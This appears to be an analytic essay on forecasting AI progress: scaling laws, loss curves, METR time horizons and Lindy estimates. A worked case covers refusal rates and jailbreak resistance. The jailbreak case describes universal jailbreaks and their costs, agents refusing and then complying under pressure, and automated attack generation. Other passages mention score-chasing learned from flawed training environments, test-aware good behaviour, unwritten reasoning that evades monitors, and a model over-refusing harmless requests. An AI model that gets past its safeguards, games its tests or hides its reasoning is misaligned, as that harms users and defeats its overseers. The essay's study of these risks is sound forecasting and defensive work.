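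*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate loss. Researchers give the model the first three words and check the probability it assigns to the last. They do this for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

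A scaling law relates this loss to the training compute C:

L(C) = E + K/C^α.

E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, called the reducible loss, shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute. A fit DeepMind published in 2022 implies that E is about 1.69 and α about 0.15 for the text it used. The table starts from a model with a reducible loss of 0.25.

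| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.25 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 10× | 0.18 | 1.87 | 15.5% |
| 100× | 0.13 | 1.82 | 16.3% |
| 1,000× | 0.09 | 1.78 | 16.9% |

Each row removes 29% of the remaining reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times as much compute. The law fails when a new model's loss misses the fitted curve. A flattening loss curve is not evidence of failure, because the gains get smaller even when the law holds perfectly.

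The formula also describes only one way of training. Better methods lower K, so a developer can reach the same loss with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) lists changes to model architectures, optimisation algorithms and software among these improvements.

### The correction of 2022

OpenAI's 2020 paper fitted power laws to loss and concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. DeepMind's fit, two years later, separated the effect of the number of parameters N from that of the number of training tokens D:

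L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula, limited size added 0.05 to Gopher's loss and limited text added 0.25, so most of its reducible loss came from too little text. DeepMind then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calls the 2020 recipe a mistake that developers corrected only in 2022.

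Whether the scaling law ended in 2022 depends on how a forecaster defined it. Loss kept falling predictably with compute, but along a curve with lower loss for the same compute than the 2020 curve. For a safety planner, the old recipe was wrong in the more dangerous direction, because a given amount of compute could produce a more capable model than the recipe implied.

### The loss figures of November and December 2026

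OpenAI and Anthropic have now both published their models' loss by date. Raschka would still have liked OpenAI's chart to have training compute on the horizontal axis, which a test of the scaling law requires.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity (another name for loss) was about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It then barely moved for almost three years. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored much like GPT-4, and that the main exception to this plateau was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. Equivalently, the typical probability given to the right token rose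 from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 40% with GPT-4 and 48% with the unreleased model.

The long flat stretch does not show that the scaling law failed, because OpenAI may have chosen not to train much larger base models while it was getting more improvement from reinforcement learning. The larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, which fits that explanation.

Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on 4 December. The table uses the values that 机器之心 took from the charts.

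| Period | Loss at start and end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025 | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.018 |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
| April to November 2026 | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 |

The last figure is for the most capable model Anthropic was using internally, whereas the earlier ones are for released models. This exaggerates the speedup somewhat, because internal models are ahead of released ones. The loss levels also can't be compared with OpenAI's. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

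Mowshowitz reported that Toby Ord worried the sudden bend in OpenAI's chart might be a measurement artefact. OpenAI had little held-out text to test on, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Anthropic's curve also steepens in 2026, on different data, which makes an artefact less likely to be the whole explanation. But Anthropic's loss fell only about 2.4 times as fast as in its first period, while OpenAI's fell about seven times as fast, so the size of the acceleration remains uncertain.

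Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on the same day that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the best in the world, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explained that better algorithms had contributed so much that total training compute was now a poor guide to a model's ability. A developer might even stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any one run.

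If so, the scaling law could hold for every recipe and still be of little use for forecasting dates, because K keeps falling. The fall in K also causes trouble for regulation, since California's and New York's frontier AI laws both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has been asking for a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June.

### From loss to capability

Some forecasters predict loss from compute, then test scores from loss. The second step assumes that models with the same loss have similar abilities. The figures Kaplan published, which use Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, are strong evidence against this assumption.

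| Model | Loss, in its developer's units | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

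From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. The gain came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not capture. The ratio of score gain to loss reduction also varies among more recent models. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.2 and the internal model, loss fell six times as far but the score rose by only 6.9 points.

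Models with much lower loss still score much higher, and Raschka found it striking how well log-perplexity still tracks what users notice. Faisal quoted Kaplan as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A developer trying to prepare safeguards in time needs the upper bound.

People also can't tell from a forecast of loss which abilities to expect. According to Overfeed.news, OpenAI said that a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and that further transformative capabilities should follow at around 0.68 to 0.7. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quoted, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

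### Perplexity as a limit on AI

These gaps matter most for the proposal to base shared limits on loss. Pachocki had good reasons for choosing it, which 机器之心 summarised: loss measures broad ability in one number, it does not max out as ordinary tests do, and it can give warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model might become dangerous.

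But if regulators had set a limit of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also expected the limit to change what developers do. A company can make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, because customers don't choose models by their loss. To make a model look worse on capability tests, the company would have to make a worse product or lie. A limit on pretraining could also push companies to apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Kaplan thought this might be less safe, because a flaw in one of the thousands of training environments can teach a model to chase scores.

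Anthropic's evidence for that last point is suggestive at best. In automated audits of four models that went through similar later training, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test, which may be why it behaved better. Kaplan also accepted that models with lower loss can do more without writing it down, but argued that monitors would improve too.

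Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination seems a better basis for a limit than loss alone. Loss was a useful indicator partly because developers had no reason to distort it, and a binding limit on loss would give them one.

### METR's time-horizon trend

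Time horizons measure what finished models can do, which avoids the problem of interpreting loss. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At the old rate, one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026.

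So the trend sped up. Epoch AI also found an earlier speedup, in October 2024, when growth in time horizons rose by 40% around the time reasoning models appeared. The faster rate soon makes a large difference. A 27-hour time horizon will reach about 270 hours in November 2027 if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, but about 90 hours if it doubles every seven months.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time. The analysis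 could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would affect the trend.

Equal steps on METR's time-horizon scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to re-estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid early progress was therefore easier than it looked. That can't explain the recent acceleration, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

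The most capable models are now hard to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, close to the most that METR could measure before it added new tasks. A forecaster who saw only results from the old tasks might have concluded that the trend had ended, when the tasks could no longer measure it.

The trend also describes tasks whose answers are easy to check. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that models still fell short of people on work requiring judgement. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google on real research work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. Both trends can be real, but a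 planner worried about AI automating a laboratory's research should follow the internal figures. METR's are more relevant to well-specified tasks such as finding a flaw in a program.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to assess whether AI was speeding up its own development. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

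Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The information that is still public fits at least two accounts. Based on released models alone, progress may have jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz thought the unreleased models ruled this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) combined the two accounts and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted METR's graph well.

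Whether progress jumped once or sped up lastingly matters for a forecast, because only a faster rate keeps widening the gap from the earlier trend. The same question applies to reinforcement learning. If much of the earlier speedup came from developers quickly scaling it up to match pretraining, that source of growth would run out once the two were equal in scale.

Under the example end condition, smooth improvement would have ended if the best capability score rose in a year by less than half or more than double its usual amount. METR's central estimate is at the upper limit. Its range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to tell whether the condition has been met, but a developer who had planned for the old rate would already have only about half the time they expected.

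### Alexander's seven-year trend

In May 2026, before METR published these results, Scott Alexander asked on Astral Codex Ten how long AI progress would continue. Many people had told him that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, the S-shaped curves that rise quickly and then level off. He accepted this but pointed out that it doesn't help predict when the leveling off will happen. As one example, he noted that the United Nations has repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates were about to level off, but they have kept falling.

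Alexander recommended the Lindy estimate for anyone who can't model the process. He counted AI progress from 2019 and expected it to continue for another seven years "on average", with a 22% chance of ending in less than two.

The arithmetic is correct:

1 − 7/(7 + 2) = 2/9 = 22%.

"On average" is misleading because the Pareto distribution that gives 2/9 has an infinite mean. The seven years can only be a median, the word Alexander used when he illustrated the rule with a geyser.

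The start date is harder to defend. By Alexander's own rule, a trend's age should be measured from when it last changed shape. Epoch AI found that growth in its capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and METR's trend changed that October. In May 2026, Epoch's trend was 2.1 years old, which gives it a 49% chance of changing again within two years. METR's was 1.6 years old, which gives it a 56% chance.

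Gott's rule also doesn't predict whether a trend will speed up or slow down. Alexander was answering people who expected progress to slow, but the 22% chance of a change includes speedups. If the two were equally likely, the chance of a slowdown within two years would be 11%. This strengthens the argument against a confident forecast of a plateau, but weakens it as a reason to extrapolate the present rate.

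Alexander concluded that anyone who expects AI to level off before some dangerous point should either present a model or explain why they reject the Lindy estimate. This is fair, but it applies equally to people who are sure progress will continue. On the same assumptions, there is a 42% chance that the trend ends within five years.

### The Wharton forecast

Alexander's main example of a mistaken plateau prediction was a paper from a team at Wharton. In early 2026 the team fitted several kinds of curve to METR's time horizons and predicted that growth would probably flatten. The next model did not follow the predicted curve, and by November the doubling time had shortened, the opposite of the forecast.

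S-curves are hard to use in this way because their early part contains almost no information about the ceiling. In a logistic curve, the commonest kind, growth slows in proportion to how close the level y is to its ceiling M:

growth rate = r(1 − y/M).

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours. If the ceiling were 100 hours, growth at that point would be 5% slower than on a pure exponential, so a seven-month doubling time would become 7.4 months. If the ceiling were 10,000 hours, the doubling time would still be 7.0 months. No one could tell these ceilings apart using horizon estimates that may be off by a factor of two. At a horizon of 27 hours, however, the lower ceiling would have lengthened the doubling time to 9.6 months, which METR's latest figures contradict.

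The failure is only one case. Alexander chose it for his "Hall Of Fame" of wrongly predicted plateaus, and a list of trends that did stop, such as growth in processor speed, would give the opposite impression. Extrapolating from the latest jump can go just as badly wrong. Anyone who concluded from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in April that time horizons now doubled every month would have expected more than 2,000 hours by November.

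### Limits, clocks and lifetimes

The strongest case against using age alone is that people know some of the limits on AI progress. Pretraining needs text, and by a rough estimate, a shortage of natural text would start to seriously hinder it at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP per run, or perhaps 5 × 10^28 if developers made their supply go further. A developer starting from 10^26 FLOP and growing fivefold a year would reach those points after about 2.5 and 3.9 years. Power and money may limit growth sooner. Four years of fivefold growth multiplies compute by 625, so even if each operation cost a tenth as much and used a tenth of the energy, total spending and electricity use would rise more than sixtyfold.

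These limits are less firm than they look. Alexander noted that researchers keep finding new ways of generating data, and Anthropic has stayed at the frontier with fairly small training runs. The table shows how much a firm limit, and some other changes to the assumptions, would alter Gott's forecast.

| Assumption about the seven-year-old trend | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|
| Gott's rule, as Alexander used it | 22% |
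| It must end within ten years | 38% |
| It must end within four years | 61% |
| It now ages twice as fast | 36% |
| Constant hazard of one in seven per year | 25% |
| Hazard of one in seven per year, doubling every year | 46% |

The fourth row measures time by research progress instead of calendar years. If what ends the trend depends on research progress, and that progress is now twice as fast as before, the next two years count as four. This correction is much smaller than switching to cumulative compute, which gave 96%.

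Alexander made a similar correction in an Astral Codex Ten essay on how soon a new paradigm might replace language models. He estimated a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years, based on the nine years since the Transformer was invented. But he thought it would probably come sooner than the rule implied, because the number of researchers was growing and AI would soon add to their work. The same growth in effort should also make the seven-year trend change sooner. He also expected a new paradigm to take over wherever language models stopped improving, so the capability trend could continue after the scaling law it started with stops holding.

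The last two rows test the Pareto assumption, which Alexander himself doubted, asking in passing what it would even mean for AI. Under Gott's rule, the hazard rate is one in seven per year when a trend is seven years old, and falls after that. Holding the rate constant barely changes the two-year forecast but raises the chance that the trend ends within 20 years from 74% to 94%. A rising hazard rate makes much more difference. Progress that depends on exponentially growing spending could easily have a rising rate, because each year brings the limits closer.

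### Forecasts that model the inputs

The alternative is to forecast compute and algorithms separately and work out what they imply. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms triple its effect each year (an illustrative figure), so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. With α at 0.15, the reducible loss changes as follows.

| Growth per year | Fall in reducible loss per year |
|---|---|
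| Compute 5×, algorithms 3× | 33% |
| Compute 2.5×, algorithms 3× | 26% |
| Compute stops growing, algorithms 3× | 15% |
| Compute stops growing, algorithms 10× | 29% |

This forecast gives the direction and size of the change, unlike one based on a trend's age. A halt in compute growth would slow progress by more than half if algorithms kept improving at the same rate, but would have little effect if AI researchers sped up that improvement enough.

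Compute and algorithmic progress may not be separate inputs, however. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes algorithms whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Such an algorithm might double the value of compute at 10^15 FLOP and multiply it by 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP. Forethought discusses a 2025 paper which argued that most algorithmic progress has come from a few algorithms of this kind. If so, algorithmic progress would also slow when compute stopped growing.

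Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, used METR's findings to check each link in this kind of model. The links are that more capable AI does more research, this increases the total research effort, and the added effort makes AI more capable. Davidson concluded that the first link was much stronger than he had thought. The doubling in speed at Anthropic also ruled out the view that a lack of compute for experiments was already a severe constraint, though it might still become one later. Someone who knew only how long the trend had lasted could not have learned any of this from the report.

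Forecasts that model the inputs can still be imprecise. Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model from February 2026, included in METR's *Notes*, predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data in November and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. The methods differ, but the gap of about five years is comparable to the uncertainty in Alexander's much simpler forecast.

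Some causes are also missing from most such models. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心. If other developers did the same or agreed on limits, progress over time would slow even though the scaling law still held. A planner who relies on both the scaling law and the trend over time should therefore record each new model's loss and compute as well as its release date. Outsiders could do this only if developers published their compute figures.

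## Worked case: refusal of harmful requests

Many people are trying to get around refusal, whereas nobody is trying to make scaling laws fail. Models have refused plainly worded harmful requests at a high rate since the first widely used chatbots. This ordinary refusal is a separate regularity from jailbreak resistance, which means that nobody can reliably make models comply with harmful requests. Jailbreak resistance has never held across the leading models as a group, and a few of them began to show signs of it only in 2026.

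### Refusal rates from model to model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports how often several models responded harmlessly to harmful requests, by declining or by safely redirecting the user. The test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Developers who use a model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) get it without the safety instructions that Anthropic adds in its Claude.ai app. The table's figures for Opus 4.8 come from the card Anthropic published for Opus 5 in July.

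| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not offered there |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |

On the API, the failure rate rose from 2.5% for Opus 4.8 to 5.3% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic traced most of the latest increase to questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the request itself and then give practical detail meant to reduce harm. Anthropic deliberately grades such answers strictly. Fable 5.1 also refused none of the harmless requests in the API test, so part of the apparent weakening in refusal may come from a greater willingness to help in general.

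In the earlier example, the regularity would count as gradually weakening if a flagship model refused less than 95% of a fixed list of plainly worded harmful requests. Fable 5.1 scored just under 95% through the API, though the margin of error of 0.73 points extends above that threshold. On Claude.ai, the same model scored well above it. A forecaster who hadn't specified the product in advance could argue either that the condition was met or that it wasn't.

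Other developers' results show no common trend. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled difficult harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer needless refusals. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer versions of four model families. Refusal rates fell for GPT and Claude, fell modestly for Pixtral, and rose slightly for Qwen. Ordinary refusal seems to rise and fall as developers adjust it, while staying high enough that most people don't notice the changes.

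### What an average conceals

The same average failure rate can mean different risks when someone repeats a request. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests. If every request has an independent 1% chance of getting a harmful answer each time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. If instead one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, someone with a particular request in mind has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, however often they repeat it.

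*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested one model on 50 unaltered harmful requests, repeating each 100 times. The model rarely failed on a single try. Over 100 tries, the share of requests with at least one apparent failure was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the scoring method. The 100% came from a method that checks only for common refusal phrases, so it also counts useless or incoherent answers as failures. Even 50% is far higher than a single-try test would suggest.

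An AI agent can also refuse a dangerous request and then carry it out later in the same task. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often this happened under continued pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the request after at most 10% of their refusals, Claude Haiku 4.5 after 47%, and Mistral Large 3 after 60%. GPT-4o refused at first in 57% of the tests, but more than a quarter of those refusals later failed, so it refused throughout in fewer than 43% of the tests, compared with about 70% for Opus 4.6.

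### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

The most useful measure of jailbreak resistance is how much work a skilled attacker has to do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on a wide range of harmful requests to a given model. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its testers had found one for every system they had examined. Under these attacks, the models' answers to harmful requests were about as accurate as those of similar models with no safeguards.

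By the example condition for a sharp end, jailbreak resistance had never held as of 2025, so it could not have ended. Gott's rule cannot be applied here because it requires the regularity's age, and a regularity that has never held has no age.

However, the effort required to break safeguards did rise. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse and over seven hours to defeat the later one's, roughly 40 times as long. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that protection was uneven. One model took about five hours to break for biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took 30 minutes to break and others took five hours.

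Differences in how well models withstand attacks depend mainly on how much work companies put into their defences. AISI found that a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of this variation, so a forecaster can't assume that more intelligent models will be harder to break.

The evidence from 2026 is better for a few models. Anthropic said in June that the American government, AISI, private companies and its own staff had worked for thousands of hours to break Claude Fable 5's safeguards before launch, without finding a universal jailbreak. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compared four models under identical conditions. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find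 one.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, so over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, so over $14,000 if one exists |

The $14,000 is a lower limit, like the duration of a censored case. FAR.AI called its ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and the caution was justified. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that somebody has found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

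Within days of Fable 5's launch, the American government shut down access to it because of a reported narrow jailbreak. Anthropic considered the jailbreak an edge case that involved only routine defensive work. Access returned about two weeks later. Thousands of hours of testing had supported the statement that no universal jailbreak was known, but the government evidently applied a stricter standard.

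### Models that people can download

Everything so far concerns hosted models, which run on the developer's computers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. People can cheaply remove refusal from such a model and switch off any safeguards around it, and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. Davies estimated that downloadable models were about 15 times easier to break than hosted ones.

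Developers might do better by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less to refuse. In October 2026 AISI found that this worked well for downloadable models of proteins, but that the protection might not survive further training by someone else.

Downloadable models also limit how long refusal by hosted models can keep a dangerous ability out of reach. In July 2026 AISI reported that two recent downloadable models were about as good at cyberattack tasks as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Even if a hosted model always refuses to use a dangerous ability, people may be able to get the same ability about seven months later from a model that can't effectively refuse. AISI therefore described safeguards as providing time to prepare, which it called an "adaptation buffer". The lag is a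 known time scale, so it should take precedence over Gott's rule, however long refusal has existed.

The harm a jailbreak can do shrinks for the same reason. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero on Anthropic's draft severity scale, because every ordinary scanner detects Log4Shell.

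### Counting attempts

Jailbreak resistance in a well-defended hosted model may have begun in mid-2026, about six months ago. A forecaster should count attempts to break it rather than months, because refusal doesn't weaken with time alone and there could have been a dozen attempts in that period or ten million.

Suppose testers have tried 10,000 times to make a model help with a harmful task and have always failed. Laplace's rule gives the next attempt a chance of 1/10,002, or about 0.01%. The chance of at least one success in the next 10,000 attempts is

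1 − 10,001/20,001 ≈ 50%.

| Further attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

If we knew that each attempt had exactly a 0.01% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts would be 63%. Laplace's rule gives a lower figure because the true chance per attempt may be much smaller, or even zero. The true chance may also be larger. If it were 0.03%, testers would still see 10,000 failures in a row about 5% of the time, and the next 10,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of including a success.

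Time matters only because it affects the number of attempts. If testers made 10,000 attempts over a year without success, and the public makes 10,000 a day after release, there is an even chance that an attempt will succeed within the first day. A forecaster who used the regularity's age in years would have expected that to take another year.

Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs to test Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours, and 10a Labs sent over 6,700. Neither got a working attack out of the model alone. By Laplace's rule, the public would have an even chance of succeeding within about 13,000 more attempts. If the model had ten million users, one in 10,000 of them trying 13 times each would make that many attempts.

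Counting hours of work instead of requests makes little difference here. At Trajectory Labs' pace, another 6,500 requests would take another 74 hours, and either count gives an even chance of success by then.

### Why attempts are not like draws from an urn

Attackers and developers both violate the condition that Laplace's rule depends on, an unchanging chance of success.

Attackers choose what to try. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, according to FAR.AI's summary. If each expert attempt is worth ten random ones, and 10,000 random attempts have failed, the next 10,000 expert attempts have a 91% chance of at least one success, compared with 50% for another 10,000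 random attempts.

Many attempts are also near copies of one another. If the 10,000 failures were 500 variations on each of 20 ideas, it may be more accurate to count 20 failures. The next new idea would then have a 1 in 22 chance of succeeding, or 4.5%, about 450 times the original estimate.

Automation changes both the number and the quality of jailbreak attempts. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once attempts are automated, a record of human effort is a poor guide to how long refusals will keep holding, as it was for the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

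Laplace's rule is least accurate after a success. Suppose 10,000 attempts fail and the next one works. The rule's estimate of the chance that the following attempt succeeds rises only from 0.01% to 0.02%. But if the attacker publishes the method, the next person can copy it, and their chance may be close to 100%.

Developers make refusals more reliable by patching. According to VentureBeat, outside testers' attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 89% of the time at first and less than 1% after two weeks of patches. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during everyday coding. After a patch, a record of past successful attacks overstates the danger from known methods and is of little use for estimating the danger from unknown ones.

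Because jailbreak resistance can fail and recover many times, the share of time during which a working jailbreak exists is more useful to forecast than the date of the first failure. If attackers need 60 days on average to find a new universal jailbreak after each patch, and the developer needs 14 days to fix it, one exists for 14/74, or 19%, of the time. Cutting the repair time to two days reduces this to 3%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why AI Frontiers argued for better channels for outside researchers to report what they find. A jailbreak that its discoverer keeps secret may go unrepaired for much longer.

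### Making a refusal forecast informative

The most useful evidence about ordinary refusal comes from repeating a fixed set of requests on every new model. *RefusalBench* (2026) did this with 141 prompts about biological research, running each prompt five times on three successive versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were statistically indistinguishable. Version 4.7 started refusing 23 more of the prompts and didn't stop refusing any. But 21 of the 23 were harmless and the other two were borderline, so the model had become more restrictive without getting better at catching harmful requests. A test with only harmful requests would have missed this change, and the refusal rate alone would have made it look like an improvement.

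Changes to the test can create apparent trends. Anthropic reported a score of 98.51% for Fable 5 on Claude.ai in July, but the score in the September card was 99.54%. The company attributes such differences to routine updates to its evaluations. The model's reported failure rate fell by more than two thirds, a bigger change than most of those between models. The 98.76% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 came from an English-only version of the test, so it is not a suitable starting point for a trend line.

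Tests need updating because developers may end up training on old questions and attackers' interests change. A sensible compromise is to keep a secret core of requests unchanged and run older models on any new ones. Anthropic already retests older models, so scores within one card are more comparable than scores from different cards.

For jailbreak resistance, a forecaster needs to know how hard the testers tried. "No universal jailbreak found" is stronger evidence after 3,000 hours of testing than after 16. A useful report would give the hours, the number of attempts, the testers' skill, the money spent and the point at which they stopped, along with success rates for several numbers of attempts. VentureBeat described tests in which attackers could make up to 200 attempts. By the 200th, attacks had succeeded in 70% of coding tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in none of the computer-use tests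 on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking.

Attack sets that stay the same are useful too, but they mostly measure resistance to known methods. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol, before counting the separate classifiers that also screen requests. This is a large improvement against attacks OpenAI had already collected, but the tests don't cover new methods.

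### Rising effort and copied attacks

Defences improve when developers invest in them, which is a reason for optimism. The time needed to break the safeguards rose from minutes to hours between two systems released half a year apart, and by mid-2026 thousands of hours of attempts had not produced a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. FAR.AI found that defences already exist for every weakness in its tests, so the developers with the weakest safeguards could catch up without a scientific breakthrough. Most people who want to misuse a model are not experts and will not spend weeks on it, so safeguards that take a specialist seven hours to break may be enough to stop them.

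The 40-fold rise is a poor basis for extrapolation because it comes from only two systems, and AISI took both measurements in one of the best-defended domains. Two more rises of the same size would bring seven hours to 11,200 within a year. Davies said that whenever defenders had made progress, his team had also developed more sophisticated attacks, and he thought the problem was a long way from solved. The Decoder reported that Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible".

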